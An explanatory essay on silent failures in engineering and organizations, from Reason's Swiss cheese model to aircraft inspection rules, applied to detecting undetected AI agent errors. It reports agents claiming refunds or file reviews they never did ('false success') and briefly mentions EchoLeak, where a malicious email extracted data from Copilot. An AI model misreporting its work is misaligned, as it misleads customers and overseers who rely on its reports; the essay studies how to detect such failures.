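# Latent failures and silent data corruption as precedents for undetected AI agent errors

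## What makes a failure silent

A failure is silent if it produces no error signal that anyone acts on when it occurs. Engineers have studied silent failures in aircraft, software and computer hardware for decades, because equipment that stops working without notice can stay in service for a long time. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools and acting on files, databases or websites. Companies now use agents to answer customers, write code and update business records. Agents sometimes fail silently too, for example by reporting work they did not do. Whether the older methods for finding silent failures also work on agents depends partly on what kind of silent failure an agent error is.

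### A refund that never happened

*How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, Banerjee's post on Salesforce's engineering blog, describes a hypothetical case in which a customer asks for a refund, the agent replies that it has processed it, and the customer leaves satisfied. The invoice is still open in the billing system because the agent never called the refund tool. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports a similar failure by a real agent, which promised refunds in an earlier shopkeeping trial but never processed them.

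A company would normally learn of a mistake like this from one of a handful of signals, all of which are missing here. The agent did not crash, because the conversation ended normally. The refund tool returned no error, because it received no request. The customer had a confirmation, and so had no reason to try again. The customer also has no reason to complain until a bank statement arrives without the money, and even then may blame a slow bank. Abandoning the chat halfway through might have hinted at frustration, but the customer stayed to the end. A dashboard that relied on these signals would count the conversation as a success.

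Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, uses the term "false success" for cases where an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the system shows that it did not. In an honest failure, by contrast, the agent admits that it cannot complete the task, such as applying a refund, or passes the customer to a human. The customer is still without the refund in both cases, but after an honest failure somebody knows about it. False success also occurs outside customer service. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn’t do*, asked coding agents to review sets of files and found that some skipped files and then claimed to have read them all.

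A failure can also be silent when an error signal exists. In *The model will tell you it worked when it didn’t*, the developer Leth (2026) describes a website feature that notified search engines whenever a page changed and reported how many pages it had submitted. The reported number counted attempts, all of which the service was rejecting, and Leth discovered this only while looking for something else. An error signal that nobody sees is no more useful in practice than no signal, so the definition of silent failure depends on whether anyone acts on a signal.

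### What record an agent leaves

Anyone who checked the agent's tool requests would have easily found that the refund was missing. In an agent, a program sends a language model the customer's message and a list of tools, such as one that looks up an invoice and one that issues a refund. The model produces either text for the customer or a structured request to run a tool. When it requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, repeating this until the model produces a closing message. Nothing in the loop guarantees that the closing message matches the earlier tool requests. Banerjee points out that, with identical code and instructions, one run can contain the refund call while another contains only the sentence about the refund.

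Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes two things to inspect in an agent's work, the transcript and the outcome. The transcript is the complete log of messages, tool calls, intermediate results and reasoning. The outcome is the final state of the environment. If an agent says it has booked a flight, that statement is part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

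Anyone reading the refund transcript could notice that it contains no refund call, but a call in the transcript would prove only that the agent sent an instruction. Leth had another faulty control, for clearing cached pages, which reported success even for page names that matched nothing real. A log of instructions would have looked fine, because the instruction had been sent. Someone has to check the outcome to find out whether anything changed.

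### Waiting, broken, or already wrong

People use "latent" and "silent" loosely, and the words cover situations that call for different remedies.

A latent condition is a weakness that earlier design or management decisions created and that lies dormant until other events expose it. Suppose an office manager, short of storage space, stacks boxes of paper in front of the fire exit. Every piece of equipment in the building works, and the boxes do no harm until there is a fire. An active failure, by contrast, is an unsafe act or fault whose effect people feel almost at once, such as the dropped cigarette that starts the fire. (The psychologist James Reason built an influential model of accidents on the way the two combine.)

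Agents have latent conditions in the software around them. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents incidents in a personal-assistant agent with about 40 scheduled jobs. One program in that system identified each field in the model's output by its line number. This worked until the model left out a line, which moved every later field up a place, and users received messages with a separator string where the title should have been. Another incident involved HEARTBEAT.md, a file in which any text switched on a mode that let the model answer with only an acknowledgment code. The messaging gateway removed that code before delivery. The agent's ordinary file tools could write to the file, and when the agent saved some "task complete" notes there, the user got no replies for 13 hours, although every component was working as designed.

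In engineering, a latent failure is a component failure that nobody notices and no instrument reports when it happens. An example is a smoke alarm with a dead battery. Unlike the boxes at the fire exit, this failure would show up in a simple test, because pressing the alarm's button would produce no sound.

A dead fire alarm matters only if there is also a fire, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is concerned about similar combinations in aircraft. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) explains that earlier regulations did not prevent the agency from certifying an airplane in which a latent failure and one further failure could together cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers must now limit the likelihood of such pairs where either failure could stay hidden for more than one flight. They must also include the inspections required by their safety assessments in the airplane's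 maintenance limits.

The parts of an agent system most prone to latent failure seem to be those that monitor or protect the rest, since nobody uses them on an ordinary day. Wu found 67 automated checks that had been running an empty piece of code for months, and all of them passed because empty code reports no errors. In the same system, a backup to an external drive failed for 60 days. Some of the diagnostic tools Wu used to investigate the backup failure lacked the necessary permissions and returned nothing, which made the situation appear normal.

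Silent data corruption occurs when hardware produces or stores a wrong value without reporting an error. For example, a processor may return a wrong sum, which the program then uses. Similarly, a scale at a cheese counter that reads five percent heavy still lights up and prints labels, but every customer pays too much. The harm starts with the first sale and doesn't depend on a later event, such as a fire or a second failure.

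False success resembles silent data corruption more than it resembles a dead smoke alarm, because the wrong result is in use as soon as the customer reads it and stops worrying about the refund. Wu reports a more elaborate case in which the wrong result, unlike a corrupted sum, came with an argument to support it. A malformed character in scraped text broke a request to a model, and the resulting error messages were stored where the next step expected news signals. The model at that step turned them into a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system delivered the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

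A single chain of events can move from one category to another. The line-counting program was a latent condition while the model produced every line, but once a line went missing, the program showed users the wrong text. Detection depends on the state of the system at the time of the search. An inspector who looks for broken parts will find the dead alarm but miss the boxes.

### When the monitor reports health

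Large cloud services can also fail silently, even when they are monitored. They use failure detectors, programs that check whether each component is still working, often by waiting for a regular "heartbeat" message from it. In 2017 Peng Huang and colleagues drew on incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud to describe gray failure, in which a component is neither working properly nor dead. It may lose some network packets or slowly run out of memory. Colyer's review *Gray failure* (2017) reports that they define it as a case where at least one application observes that the system is unhealthy while the system's own observer finds it healthy. Huang and colleagues named this mismatch differential observability.

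In some of the Azure incidents, a rented virtual machine had severe network trouble. The detector kept receiving its heartbeats through a helper program on the same physical computer, over a local connection that did not use the broken network, so no recovery began until a user reported the problem.

Colyer first asked whether gray failure is just inadequate monitoring. If the operators sent the service the same requests that users send, they would see what users see. Huang and colleagues had argued that a platform with many tenants cannot feasibly track how every application uses it. Their later work suggests that the objection still had some merit. In *Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2018) noticed that when one component gets an error from another, it usually retries or falls back on an old result and reports nothing.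 Their system, Panorama, adds the missing report. It detected each of 15 reproduced gray failures in under seven seconds, while existing detectors caught only one of them within 300 seconds. Much of the evidence needed to detect these failures was already inside the systems, in components whose job was not monitoring.

Panorama depends on some requester meeting an error. Huang and colleagues warn that if an intermediate layer accepts a request and holds it, the request can look successful even though the component behind that layer has failed. An agent's closing message has much the same effect. In the refund case, the company's monitor reports no problem, and the customer would not report one until the bank statement arrives. Only then does the case meet the strict definition of gray failure. Wu similarly compares gray failure, which deprives the detector of a signal, with a fabricated report,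 which gives the human reader a false one. The only evidence against the agent's report of the refund is in the billing database, which somebody has to query.

### Is the component faulty, and which results are wrong?

Every practice for detecting silent failures has to address two questions: is the component faulty, and which results are already wrong? Suppose the owner of a cheese counter suspects that the scale is overcharging customers. A one-kilogram weight will show whether the scale is faulty, but finding out which customers overpaid requires sales records and some idea of when the scale went wrong. Solving one problem can leave the other unsolved, since the owner could replace the scale without refunding anyone, or refund the one customer who complained and keep using the bad scale. The number of wrong results also grows with detection latency, the time between a failure and its discovery.

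The one-kilogram weight is a known-answer test, a task with a known correct result used to check whether a system still works. For an agent, the test might be a staged refund request on a dummy account. Because agents vary from run to run, a single pass is weak evidence of reliability. By Banerjee's arithmetic, an agent that succeeds nine times in ten will pass ten tests in a row about one time in three (0.9 to the tenth power is roughly 0.35), so even ten tests would fail to reveal its unreliability fairly often.

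The most direct way to find out whether a particular result is wrong is to check it against a reference answer, an independent statement of the correct result. In Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent, for example, the database must show a resolved ticket and a processed refund at the end, whatever the agent wrote. Reference answers can be too narrow. Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the user better than the solution the test expected. The larger problem is that a company seldom has a reference answer for a live request.

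Checking an invariant, a relation that must hold among correct results, can sometimes reveal an error without a reference answer. For example, every message that announces a refund should have a matching entry in the refund ledger. A nightly comparison of the two would catch a missing refund without anyone having to work out whether the customer deserved it. The comparison would miss a refund of the wrong amount if the message and the ledger agreed on that amount.

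A company could also have another model read the transcripts, but this helps less if the two models' errors are correlated, meaning that both go wrong on the same cases more often than chance would produce. This is a concern because Advani found that models acting as judges tended to take confident closing language as a sign of completion, and false successes in customer service contain such language.

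The evidence on silent failures comes from different kinds of work. Theory can explain how a dormant weakness and a later fault combine, and a mathematical model can show how often to inspect if someone has measured the failure rates used in it. Accident investigators reconstruct a single chain of events in great detail, but they start from visible harm, so their reports cannot show how common such chains are. Measurements across a fleet of computers yield rates, at least for the faults that the operators' tests can trigger. Production records show how long real agent failures lasted and who noticed them, but, as Wu acknowledges, they omit failures that are still silent. Benchmarks can reveal such failures because their designers know the correct end state of every task. However, they use simulated customers and orderly databases, and Advani leaves open whether false success looks the same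 in web navigation or scientific reasoning. Controlled experiments, in which researchers plant an error or change one check at a time, come closest to showing that a detection practice works, though only against the errors the researchers thought to include.

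## Latent conditions in organizational accidents

The theory of latent conditions grew out of accident reports. In the 1970s the sociologist Barry Turner read British public inquiries into disasters and found that trouble had usually been building for years before anyone recognized it. *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (Turner, 1976) compared three disasters and found common features, including rigid institutional beliefs, neglect of complaints from outsiders and "decoy phenomena" that distracted people from the more serious danger. Turner named the long build-up to a disaster "incubation" two years later in the book *Man-Made Disasters*.

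*Disaster Incubation*, a short online introduction to Turner's idea, explains that people may know about the factors that build up before a disaster and still neglect them or resign themselves to them. A disaster can therefore incubate even while somebody is complaining about those factors.

### Resident pathogens

James Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, compared an organization's weaknesses to "resident pathogens", which stay in the body without causing disease until they combine with stress or a toxin. On this view, a well-defended system breaks down only when several weaknesses coincide with a local trigger. Reason first called these weaknesses latent errors or latent failures, but he later switched to "latent conditions" because a decision can create a weakness without being a mistake.

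Reason proposed several hypotheses about pathogens, first in a 1988 workshop paper. He suggested that accidents become more likely as pathogens accumulate, and that complex and opaque systems contain more of them, although a simple system with few defences needs fewer to fail. He also suggested that senior people have more opportunity to create them than junior people. The most important hypothesis for detection is that anyone with enough access to a system and knowledge of it can assess its pathogens before an accident, but nobody can foresee all the local triggers. For example, an inspector can see boxes in front of a fire exit but can't predict who will drop a cigarette, or when.

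Reason also thought organizations wasted effort trying to prevent the last unsafe act from recurring. Poor training, for example, is a general weakness, or "type", that can produce a huge variety of particular errors, or "tokens". If a company bans one of those errors, another will soon occur, but improving the training may eliminate a whole class of them.

Reason acknowledged that he had established little of this. He called the terms "unacceptably vague" and wrote that, to test the metaphor, researchers would have to find general indicators of an organization's health, comparable to blood pressure, and show that these correlated with accident rates across many kinds of system. The metaphor would fail, he wrote, if investigators could recognize latent conditions only after an accident.

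### From a napkin to Swiss cheese

*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the Swiss cheese diagram to a pub in 1987, where the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin and James Reason added holes. Wreathall brought the idea of defence in depth from nuclear engineering, where designers put several safeguards between a hazard and the people it could harm. His planes covered a whole organization, from decision makers through line management, preconditions (such as rested staff and working equipment) and productive activities to the defences.

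In the early 1990s, Rob Lee, an Australian air safety investigator, suggested comparing defences against accidents to slices of cheese, and Reason presented the comparison to doctors in *Human error* (2000). The holes in each slice are weaknesses in that defence. A hazard causes harm only when holes in many slices line up for a moment. The holes keep opening, closing and moving, unlike those in real cheese.

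Latent conditions can contribute to holes in defences either by making errors more likely, as understaffing does, or by leaving a lasting gap, as an alarm that nobody trusts does. Active failures usually make short-lived holes. Reason compared active failures to mosquitoes, which people can swat one at a time but which keep coming, and latent conditions to the swamps where the mosquitoes breed.

### The Herald of Free Enterprise

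On 6 March 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water flooded in and the ship capsized. The UK government's *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015) gives the death toll as 193.

Mr Justice Sheen, who led the formal investigation, found that the crew member responsible for closing the doors was asleep in his cabin. The officer in charge of loading left the area believing that somebody was coming to close them. In Wreathall's scheme, these active failures belong to productive activities. If Sheen had stopped there, he would have blamed two or three tired men.

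Preconditions and line management explain why the men were tired and hurried. Reason describes the crew as overworked, undermanned and under strong pressure from management to meet a tight schedule for docking at Dover. That schedule came from the decision makers, who had to balance punctuality against safety. Reason argues that companies tend to favor production in such conflicts because its results are quick and easy to read. A ferry company learns every day whether its ships were late, but it learns very little about safety from a voyage on which nothing went wrong, even if the ship came close to an accident.

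The defences had a gap because the captain could not see the bow doors from the bridge and had no indicator light to show their position. He relied on his officers to report problems, so when he heard nothing, he assumed the ship was ready for sea. Captains in the fleet had asked for indicator lights, but managers had refused their requests.

An unusually high tide and an unsuitable berth also acted as a local trigger. They had left the ship trimmed nose-down, which brought the open doorway closer to the water. Few people would have predicted that combination for that evening. The missing light was much easier to find, because anyone could have asked on any day in port how the captain would know if the doors were open.

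### Looking for weaknesses before an accident

Reason described the information that managers could use as a set of feedback loops. Most organizations have only the first, which reports accidents and injuries too late to prevent them. A second loop audits unsafe acts, but the results usually reach only supervisors. Further loops would report underlying weaknesses, such as poor training or bad scheduling, but Reason rarely saw these loops in place. Tripod, a project that Shell funded in the late 1980s, tried to supply this missing information with a list of general failure types that an auditor could look for in an organization that had not yet had an accident.

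Near misses are another source. In 1983 another ferry in the same fleet, the *Pride of Free Enterprise*, sailed from Dover with its doors open. This was what Reason calls a "free lesson", because it exposed the weakness without causing harm.

Organizations can learn from near misses only if people report them, and people who expect punishment tend to keep quiet. Reason therefore asks for a "just culture", in which everyone understands the line between blameless error and blameworthy conduct. He cites a finding from aircraft maintenance that about 90 percent of quality lapses were blameless. The best-known application is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the FAA since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes identifying details. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if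 the person reported it within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes. These reports can reveal a confusing chart or a badly placed switch, but they can't show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people encountered it and didn't report it.

The evidence that these practices find problems early is weaker than their popularity suggests. Reason drew on an analysis by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations of 387 root causes behind 180 significant events at power plants. People had created at least 92 percent of the causes, but operators had initiated only about 8 percent. The 8 percent appears to count only failures to follow procedures (16 percent of the 52 percent classed as human performance problems), and it would be higher if operators were also responsible for some of the miscommunication and lack of knowledge. The analysis supports the view that causes lie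 far from the control room, but because it began with events that had already happened, it does not show that an audit would have found those causes in time.

In a 1983 comparison by Kjellén of companies matched on other variables, an effective safety information system ranked second only to senior managers' concern for safety in separating safe companies from unsafe ones. But managers who care about safety probably also build better information systems, so it is hard to say how many accidents the systems themselves prevented.

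Some organizations found the problem early and then failed to act. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that this is typical of disasters, and that people wrongly remember them as freak events. Engineers repeatedly warned that the space shuttle Challenger's rockets were riskier in cold weather. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department's own stress test showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bond holdings. The bank responded by changing assumptions in the risk model, and it collapsed about two and a half years later. These cases support Reason's belief that people can see latent conditions in advance. They also suggest that an organization gains little from better detection unless somebody has the authority to stop the risky activity.

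### What critics say about the model

Critics most often complain that the Swiss cheese model is too general. It offers no method for deciding what counts as a slice or a hole in a real workplace, and people interpret the diagram differently. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, showed the diagram to health professionals who knew the model. Only 30 percent identified an active error as one of the holes, and about half wrongly thought the arrow led to an error rather than an accident.

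Reason conceded that no crucial experiment could refute the model and said he had never intended it to be scientific on that level. Larouzee and Le Coze defend it on similar grounds, arguing that a loose picture lets people with different training discuss the same accident and that this one moved attention from individual workers to whole organizations. These are good reasons to use the model for teaching, but they are less help to an auditor who has to decide which of forty weaknesses to fix first.

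A second complaint comes from Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, who argues that investigators who already know the outcome see a clear path to it that nobody could have seen at the time. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, replies that hindsight is a bias when the aim is to assign blame but an advantage when the aim is prevention. Investigators only need to find necessary, or "but-for", causes, without which the accident would not have happened, even if those causes would not have allowed anyone to predict it. Every accident has infinitely many of these, so Hopkins recommends concentrating on the ones that somebody could have controlled.

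This seems right about blame, but it leaves a selection problem. An investigation of the *Herald* does not cover the other ferries that had tight schedules and small crews and arrived safely. Larouzee and Le Coze report that Reason himself observed that almost any accident analysis will find latent conditions if it goes deep enough. By 1997 he suspected that the search for remote causes had gone too far.

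Critics also say the model ignores interactions. Erik Hollnagel classes it as "complex linear" because its arrow passes through the slices in order, whereas he argues that causes and effects in real systems influence one another. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, calls it a new version of the domino model from the 1930s, in which each event triggers the next. She adds that it assumes the barriers are independent.

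Hopkins convincingly answers the comparison with dominoes. The fall of the first domino is enough to bring down the row, whereas in Reason's model the next barrier normally holds when one fails. Hopkins is less convincing on independence, where he accepts that real barriers often depend on each other but says that this "is not the fault of the model". A manager who cuts a ferry's crew weakens both the person doing a job and the person checking it, and Reason's picture cannot show that one decision made the holes in both barriers. Anyone who uses the picture to justify multiplying the barriers' miss rates together is relying on the independence that Hopkins concedes is often missing.

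Larouzee and Le Coze call the model systemic because it includes senior decision makers. They also suggest that commercial rivalry motivated some of the criticism, since Reason and Wreathall ran a consultancy together and other consultants had an interest in replacing their product. This rivalry may explain the tone of the dispute, but it is irrelevant to whether barriers fail together.

### Applying the model to agents

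*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts this tradition to agents. It cites an aviation scheme that sorts the causes of accidents into four levels, from organizational influences down to unsafe acts, and proposes three categories of its own. System factors are fixed features of the agent, such as its training data, its standing instructions (the system prompt) and the program that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors are specific to a particular use, including the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe behaviour, without assuming that an agent has a humanlike mind.

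Cognitive errors are closest to Reason's active failures, and many of the system and contextual factors can act as latent conditions. Ezell and colleagues mention a support agent that bases its advice on each customer's order history. Sometimes a rate limit, a cap on how many requests a program may send in a given period, blocks the lookup, and the agent gives generic advice instead. Suppose this agent works for a company that sells coffee machines, and a customer asks for a new water filter. The lookup fails, so the agent picks the best-selling filter, tells the customer that it fits their machine, and orders it. The customer puts the filter in a drawer and finds out three months later that it doesn't fit.

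The active error is the statement that the filter fits, which the agent made without knowing which machine the customer owned. The latent conditions were in place before the customer wrote:

- The system prompt told the agent to make a specific recommendation every time and didn't mention missing order histories.
- The connecting program turned a blocked lookup into an empty list, so the agent received no error message.
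- The agent had permission to place small orders without anyone's approval.
- The company had set the rate limit during a pilot with a few dozen customers, then opened the service to everyone just before a holiday sale.

The sale was the local trigger. A developer who responds by adding "never recommend a filter without checking the machine" to the prompt has addressed only one instance of the failure, and the agent may still guess about descaling kits.

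Before launch, a reviewer could have asked what the agent receives when a lookup fails, and blocked a lookup on a test account to find out, even though nobody could have predicted which customer would get which wrong part. Reports from staff would also help, since those who handle returns would be among the first to notice a run of wrong filters. The example makes the review look easier than it would be because it starts from a known error. A real reviewer might face a long prompt and dozens of tools without knowing which gap mattered.

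Investigating the error would require records. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep complete logs of the inputs and outputs of the model and each connected component, and a history of changes to the system. Their example of what is lost without such records is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract private data. Public accounts describe what happened, but not whether the model mistook the email's hidden instructions for a user's request or recognized that they weren't and complied anyway.

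Storage costs and privacy limit how long companies keep logs, so Ezell and colleagues suggest a default period that a company can extend if it needs to investigate. At the time they wrote, Anthropic's default was 30 days. An extendable default works for incidents that somebody notices quickly. But when a failure is silent, nobody knows to extend the period, and the record of the filter order could be gone two months before the customer opened the drawer.

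Kroll and colleagues have a more basic objection to thinking about AI safety in layers. They describe the Swiss cheese model as an older approach that treats failure as random, and they argue that safety is a property of the whole system, including the organization that runs it. Companies that add filters and benchmarks one at a time may have safe components in an unsafe system. Documents and audits can become formalities if nobody uses them to make decisions.

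The charge of randomness applies more to the picture of shifting holes than to Reason's theory, which traces latent conditions to particular decisions. The point about components is harder to answer, because nothing was broken in the coffee machine case. The rate limit protected the database as intended, the connecting program returned a valid list, and the agent followed its prompt by making a specific recommendation. Someone who reviewed the prompt, the rate limit and the ordering permission separately could reasonably have approved all three.

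## The arithmetic of inspecting for hidden failures

Nothing had broken in the coffee machine case, but many silent failures do involve a broken part. Engineers have worked out how often to inspect for these failures. The calculation needs little more than the part's failure rate and the time between inspections.

### Backups that nobody uses

Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap developed their approach to maintenance at United Airlines. According to their *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978), a scheduled maintenance program contains only four types of task. Mechanics can inspect an item for signs that it is about to fail, rework it by a certain age, discard it by a certain age, or inspect it for failures the crew has not noticed.

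Engineers call an inspection for existing, unnoticed failures a failure-finding task. It suits items with a hidden function, meaning one whose loss nobody would notice during normal work. A hospital's emergency generator has a hidden function, so somebody has to start it on a schedule to check that it still works. The test limits how long the hospital relies on a failed generator, but it doesn't prevent the failure.

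Analysts often overlook hidden functions. In *Understanding Hidden Failures in RCM Analyses* (Efficient Plant, 2003), Neil Bloom, who managed maintenance programs at the San Onofre nuclear plant in California, gives the example of two parallel pumps. Either pump can supply enough water alone, and neither has its own failure indicator. An analyst who asks what happens if one pump fails will answer "nothing", and may decide that staff can leave it alone until it breaks. But after that failure, the plant depends on a single pump without anyone knowing. A valve that stops water flowing backward can also jam open without any effect while both pumps are running.

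Bloom recommends leaving a part until it breaks only if the staff would notice the failure and it would cause no serious harm. If they wouldn't notice it, the analyst has to ask what would happen if something else failed too.

In an agent system, hidden functions include a backup model for when the main one is unavailable, a spending limit, and a way to pass difficult customers to a human.

### How long a dead part stays dead

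Suppose a part fails at a constant rate λ, and mechanics test it every T hours and repair it at once if it is dead. Just after a test, the probability that the part is dead is zero. After t hours it is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. The probability therefore rises almost linearly to about λT just before the next test, and its average over the interval is about λT/2. The average is half the maximum because a part that fails between two tests fails, on average, halfway through the interval and stays dead until the next test.

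For example, if a smoke alarm fails about once in ten years and its owner tests it once a year, λT = 0.1. If a fire starts at a random moment, there is about a 5% chance that the alarm is dead. Monthly tests would reduce this to about 0.4%. Operators of large computer fleets face the same kind of choice when they decide how often to test their processors.

The approximation works well when λT is at most about 0.1. The exact average is 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT), which gives 4.8% for the yearly test. If the owner tested the alarm once every ten years, the approximation would give 50%, but the exact answer is 37%. For a test every twenty years, the approximation gives 100%, which would mean that the alarm is always dead.

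Both formulas also assume that the test finds every failure and never causes one. Pressing the button on some alarms checks the battery and the horn but not the smoke sensor. Every test would miss a dead sensor, so for that failure T is the life of the alarm.

The danger from a hidden fault depends on how long it lasts as well as how often it arises, though people often consider only the failure rate. MathPages' *Quantifying Latent Risk*, whose author helped update the aviation industry's safety assessment guidelines, gives the example of a hidden fault that leaves an airplane one failure away from catastrophe. Suppose this fault arises seven times in the life of a fleet. If it lasts ten flights each time, the fleet makes 70 flights in that condition. If mechanics inspect only every 10,000 flights, the same seven faults lead to 70,000 such flights. That figure assumes that every fault lasts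 for a whole inspection interval. Faults that began at random times would last about half as long on average, but the danger would still be hundreds of times greater than with ten-flight faults.

### The aircraft rule of 2024

In August 2024 the FAA put limits of this kind into 14 CFR 25.1309, the US rule on the safety of systems in large airplanes. Paragraph (b)(4) covers "significant" latent failures, meaning those that would produce a hazardous or catastrophic condition in combination with one or more specific failures or events. Manufacturers must eliminate these failures as far as is practical and, where that isn't practical, minimize how long they stay hidden. Neither requirement applies if the system would meet its safety targets even with the latent failure already present.

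The FAA guidance published with the rule, *AC 25.1309 1B*, ranks ways to detect latent failures. The best option is a monitor that alerts the crew, because the failure is then no longer latent. If that isn't practical, the manufacturer should design in frequent checks, such as a self-test at each power-up or a check before the first flight of the day. The FAA prefers these to scheduled maintenance at long intervals.

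Paragraph (b)(5) is stricter. It applies to catastrophes that need only two failures, where either one could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that:

- adding further fault tolerance is impractical;
- once a latent failure is present, the chance that an active failure will complete the catastrophe is "remote", which the guidance puts at about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour or less;
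- the probabilities of all the latent failures that could combine with a given active failure add up to no more than 1/1000.

For a single latent failure with a rate of one per million flight hours, the last condition allows an inspection interval of 1,000 hours, since 1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/1,000. According to MathPages, this product is the probability that the part has failed by the last flight before the inspection. The average probability over the interval is half that, 1 in 2,000, so an engineer who mistakenly applied the limit to the average would inspect every 2,000 hours. If two such parts could each combine with the same active failure, the limit would apply to the sum of their probabilities, and mechanics would have to inspect both every 500 hours.

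Even an inspection interval of 1,000 hours may be too long, because the catastrophe must also be "extremely improbable", or about one in a billion per flight hour. If the probability of the latent failure is 1 in 1,000, the other failure must not happen more than about once in a million hours. If it happens once in 100,000 hours, the FAA calculates that the latent probability must come down to 1 in 10,000. For the same part, that means an inspection every 100 hours.

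The FAA's guidance also includes a pair of failures that breaks the rule even though its joint probability is one in a billion. The latent part fails four times per million hours and mechanics inspect it every 1,000 hours, so the probability that it has failed reaches 4/1000 before each inspection. Inspecting it every 250 hours would reduce that to 1/1000, which satisfies the limit. Without a separate limit on the latent part, a manufacturer could cite the rarity of the second failure to justify letting airplanes fly for long periods with no protection against it.

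The FAA originally proposed the 1/1000 limit for every significant latent failure, except where it was impractical. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that the limit would apply even to failures that matter only when three or four others also occur. The FAA kept the limit as a requirement in (b)(5) but made it one acceptable way to comply with (b)(4). The guidance accepts longer intervals between inspections when inspecting would require invasive work beside the runway, because mechanics make mistakes and a proper maintenance facility is a safer place for that work.

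### Uncorrected errors in an agent's work

The smoke alarm formula applies directly to the protective parts of an agent system. If the route to a human breaks about once a year and someone tests it monthly, the route will be down about 4% of the time. A daily test would cut that to about 0.1%, and an automatic test with a dummy customer costs very little to run.

Wrong results need a slightly different calculation because they accumulate. An alarm that has failed can't fail again until someone repairs it, but an agent that missed one refund this morning can miss another this afternoon. Consider a hypothetical agent that completes 500 tasks a day and silently gets 2% of them wrong, which adds ten errors a day. If auditors check all the work every 30 days, find every error and correct it immediately, uncorrected errors climb from zero to 300 before each audit and average about 150. With weekly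 audits, they peak at 70 and average 35.

Multiplying the ten errors a day by the mean detection latency, which is 15 days for a monthly audit, gives the same answer. Auditing weekly doesn't require these perfect auditors to check more tasks in total, since they check each task once either way. The agent still makes 300 errors a month, but customers wait less time for the correction. Even a weekly audit comes too late for an error that makes someone miss a flight.

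Auditors miss some errors. Let d be the probability that an audit finds a given error, and assume that audits are independent. An error waits half an interval, on average, for the first audit after it occurs. Finding it takes 1/d audits on average, which adds 1/d − 1 full intervals. The mean latency is therefore T/2 + T(1/d − 1), or T(1/d − 1/2). When d is 1, this is the familiar T/2. When d is 0.5, it is one and a half intervals, so a monthly audit has a mean latency of 45 days and leaves 450 errors uncorrected.

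| Chance that an audit finds an error | Uncorrected errors, audit every 30 days | Uncorrected errors, audit every 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 150 | 35 |
| 50% | 450 | 105 |
| 10% | 2,850 | 665 |

On these figures, a weekly audit that finds half the errors does better than a perfect monthly one, which favors quick, frequent checks over slow, thorough ones. But the auditors have to keep rechecking old tasks, because they can find an error they missed in March only by looking at March's tasks again. The workload therefore grows every month unless they eventually stop checking the oldest tasks, and any errors still in those tasks will then remain.

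The bigger problem is the assumption that each audit has a fresh chance of finding an error. Some errors are hard to see because of something like a confident closing message, which may fool the same auditor every time. Suppose auditors always find half of the errors and never find the other half. Each audit still finds 50% of the new errors, but five a day are never found, and more than 1,800 accumulate in a year. Checking more often with the same method wouldn't remove any of them. The company would need a different method, such as comparing the messages with the refund ledger, and a way to estimate d, such as planting known errors.

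### What a clean test record proves

So far the error rate has been an assumption, but a company could try to measure it by testing the agent before launch. If the true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of finding no errors in n tasks is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is an approximate 95% upper bound on the error rate after n tasks without an error. If the company finds no errors in 300 test tasks, the bound is 1%, which would still allow five silent errors a day in the illustration.

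The bound also assumes that the person marking the tests would recognize every error. If that person catches only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. This matters more for silent failures than for crashes, which are hard to miss.

The same arithmetic shows how many live tasks a company should sample. If the true error rate is 2%, the company must check about 150 randomly chosen tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. Seeing one would show that the agent makes errors, but nearly all of the wrong results would remain in place until the company searched the other tasks.

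Testing cannot feasibly confirm very low failure rates. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers the rate expected of flight-control systems, about one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, a single copy of the software would have to run for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without failing to demonstrate that rate. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 340 years. The paper also rejects building several versions of a program and multiplying their failure rates together, because this is valid only if the versions fail independently, and establishing independence would take as much testing as the original problem.

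Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Suppose a program has run for t hours without failing, and we considered every failure rate equally plausible before the test. The probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is then t/(t + s). For s = t this is one half, so a year without failure justifies only even odds of another. Anyone who is much more confident must be relying on something besides the test, such as a mathematical proof or trust in the people who wrote the program, and it is hard to say how much confidence these deserve.

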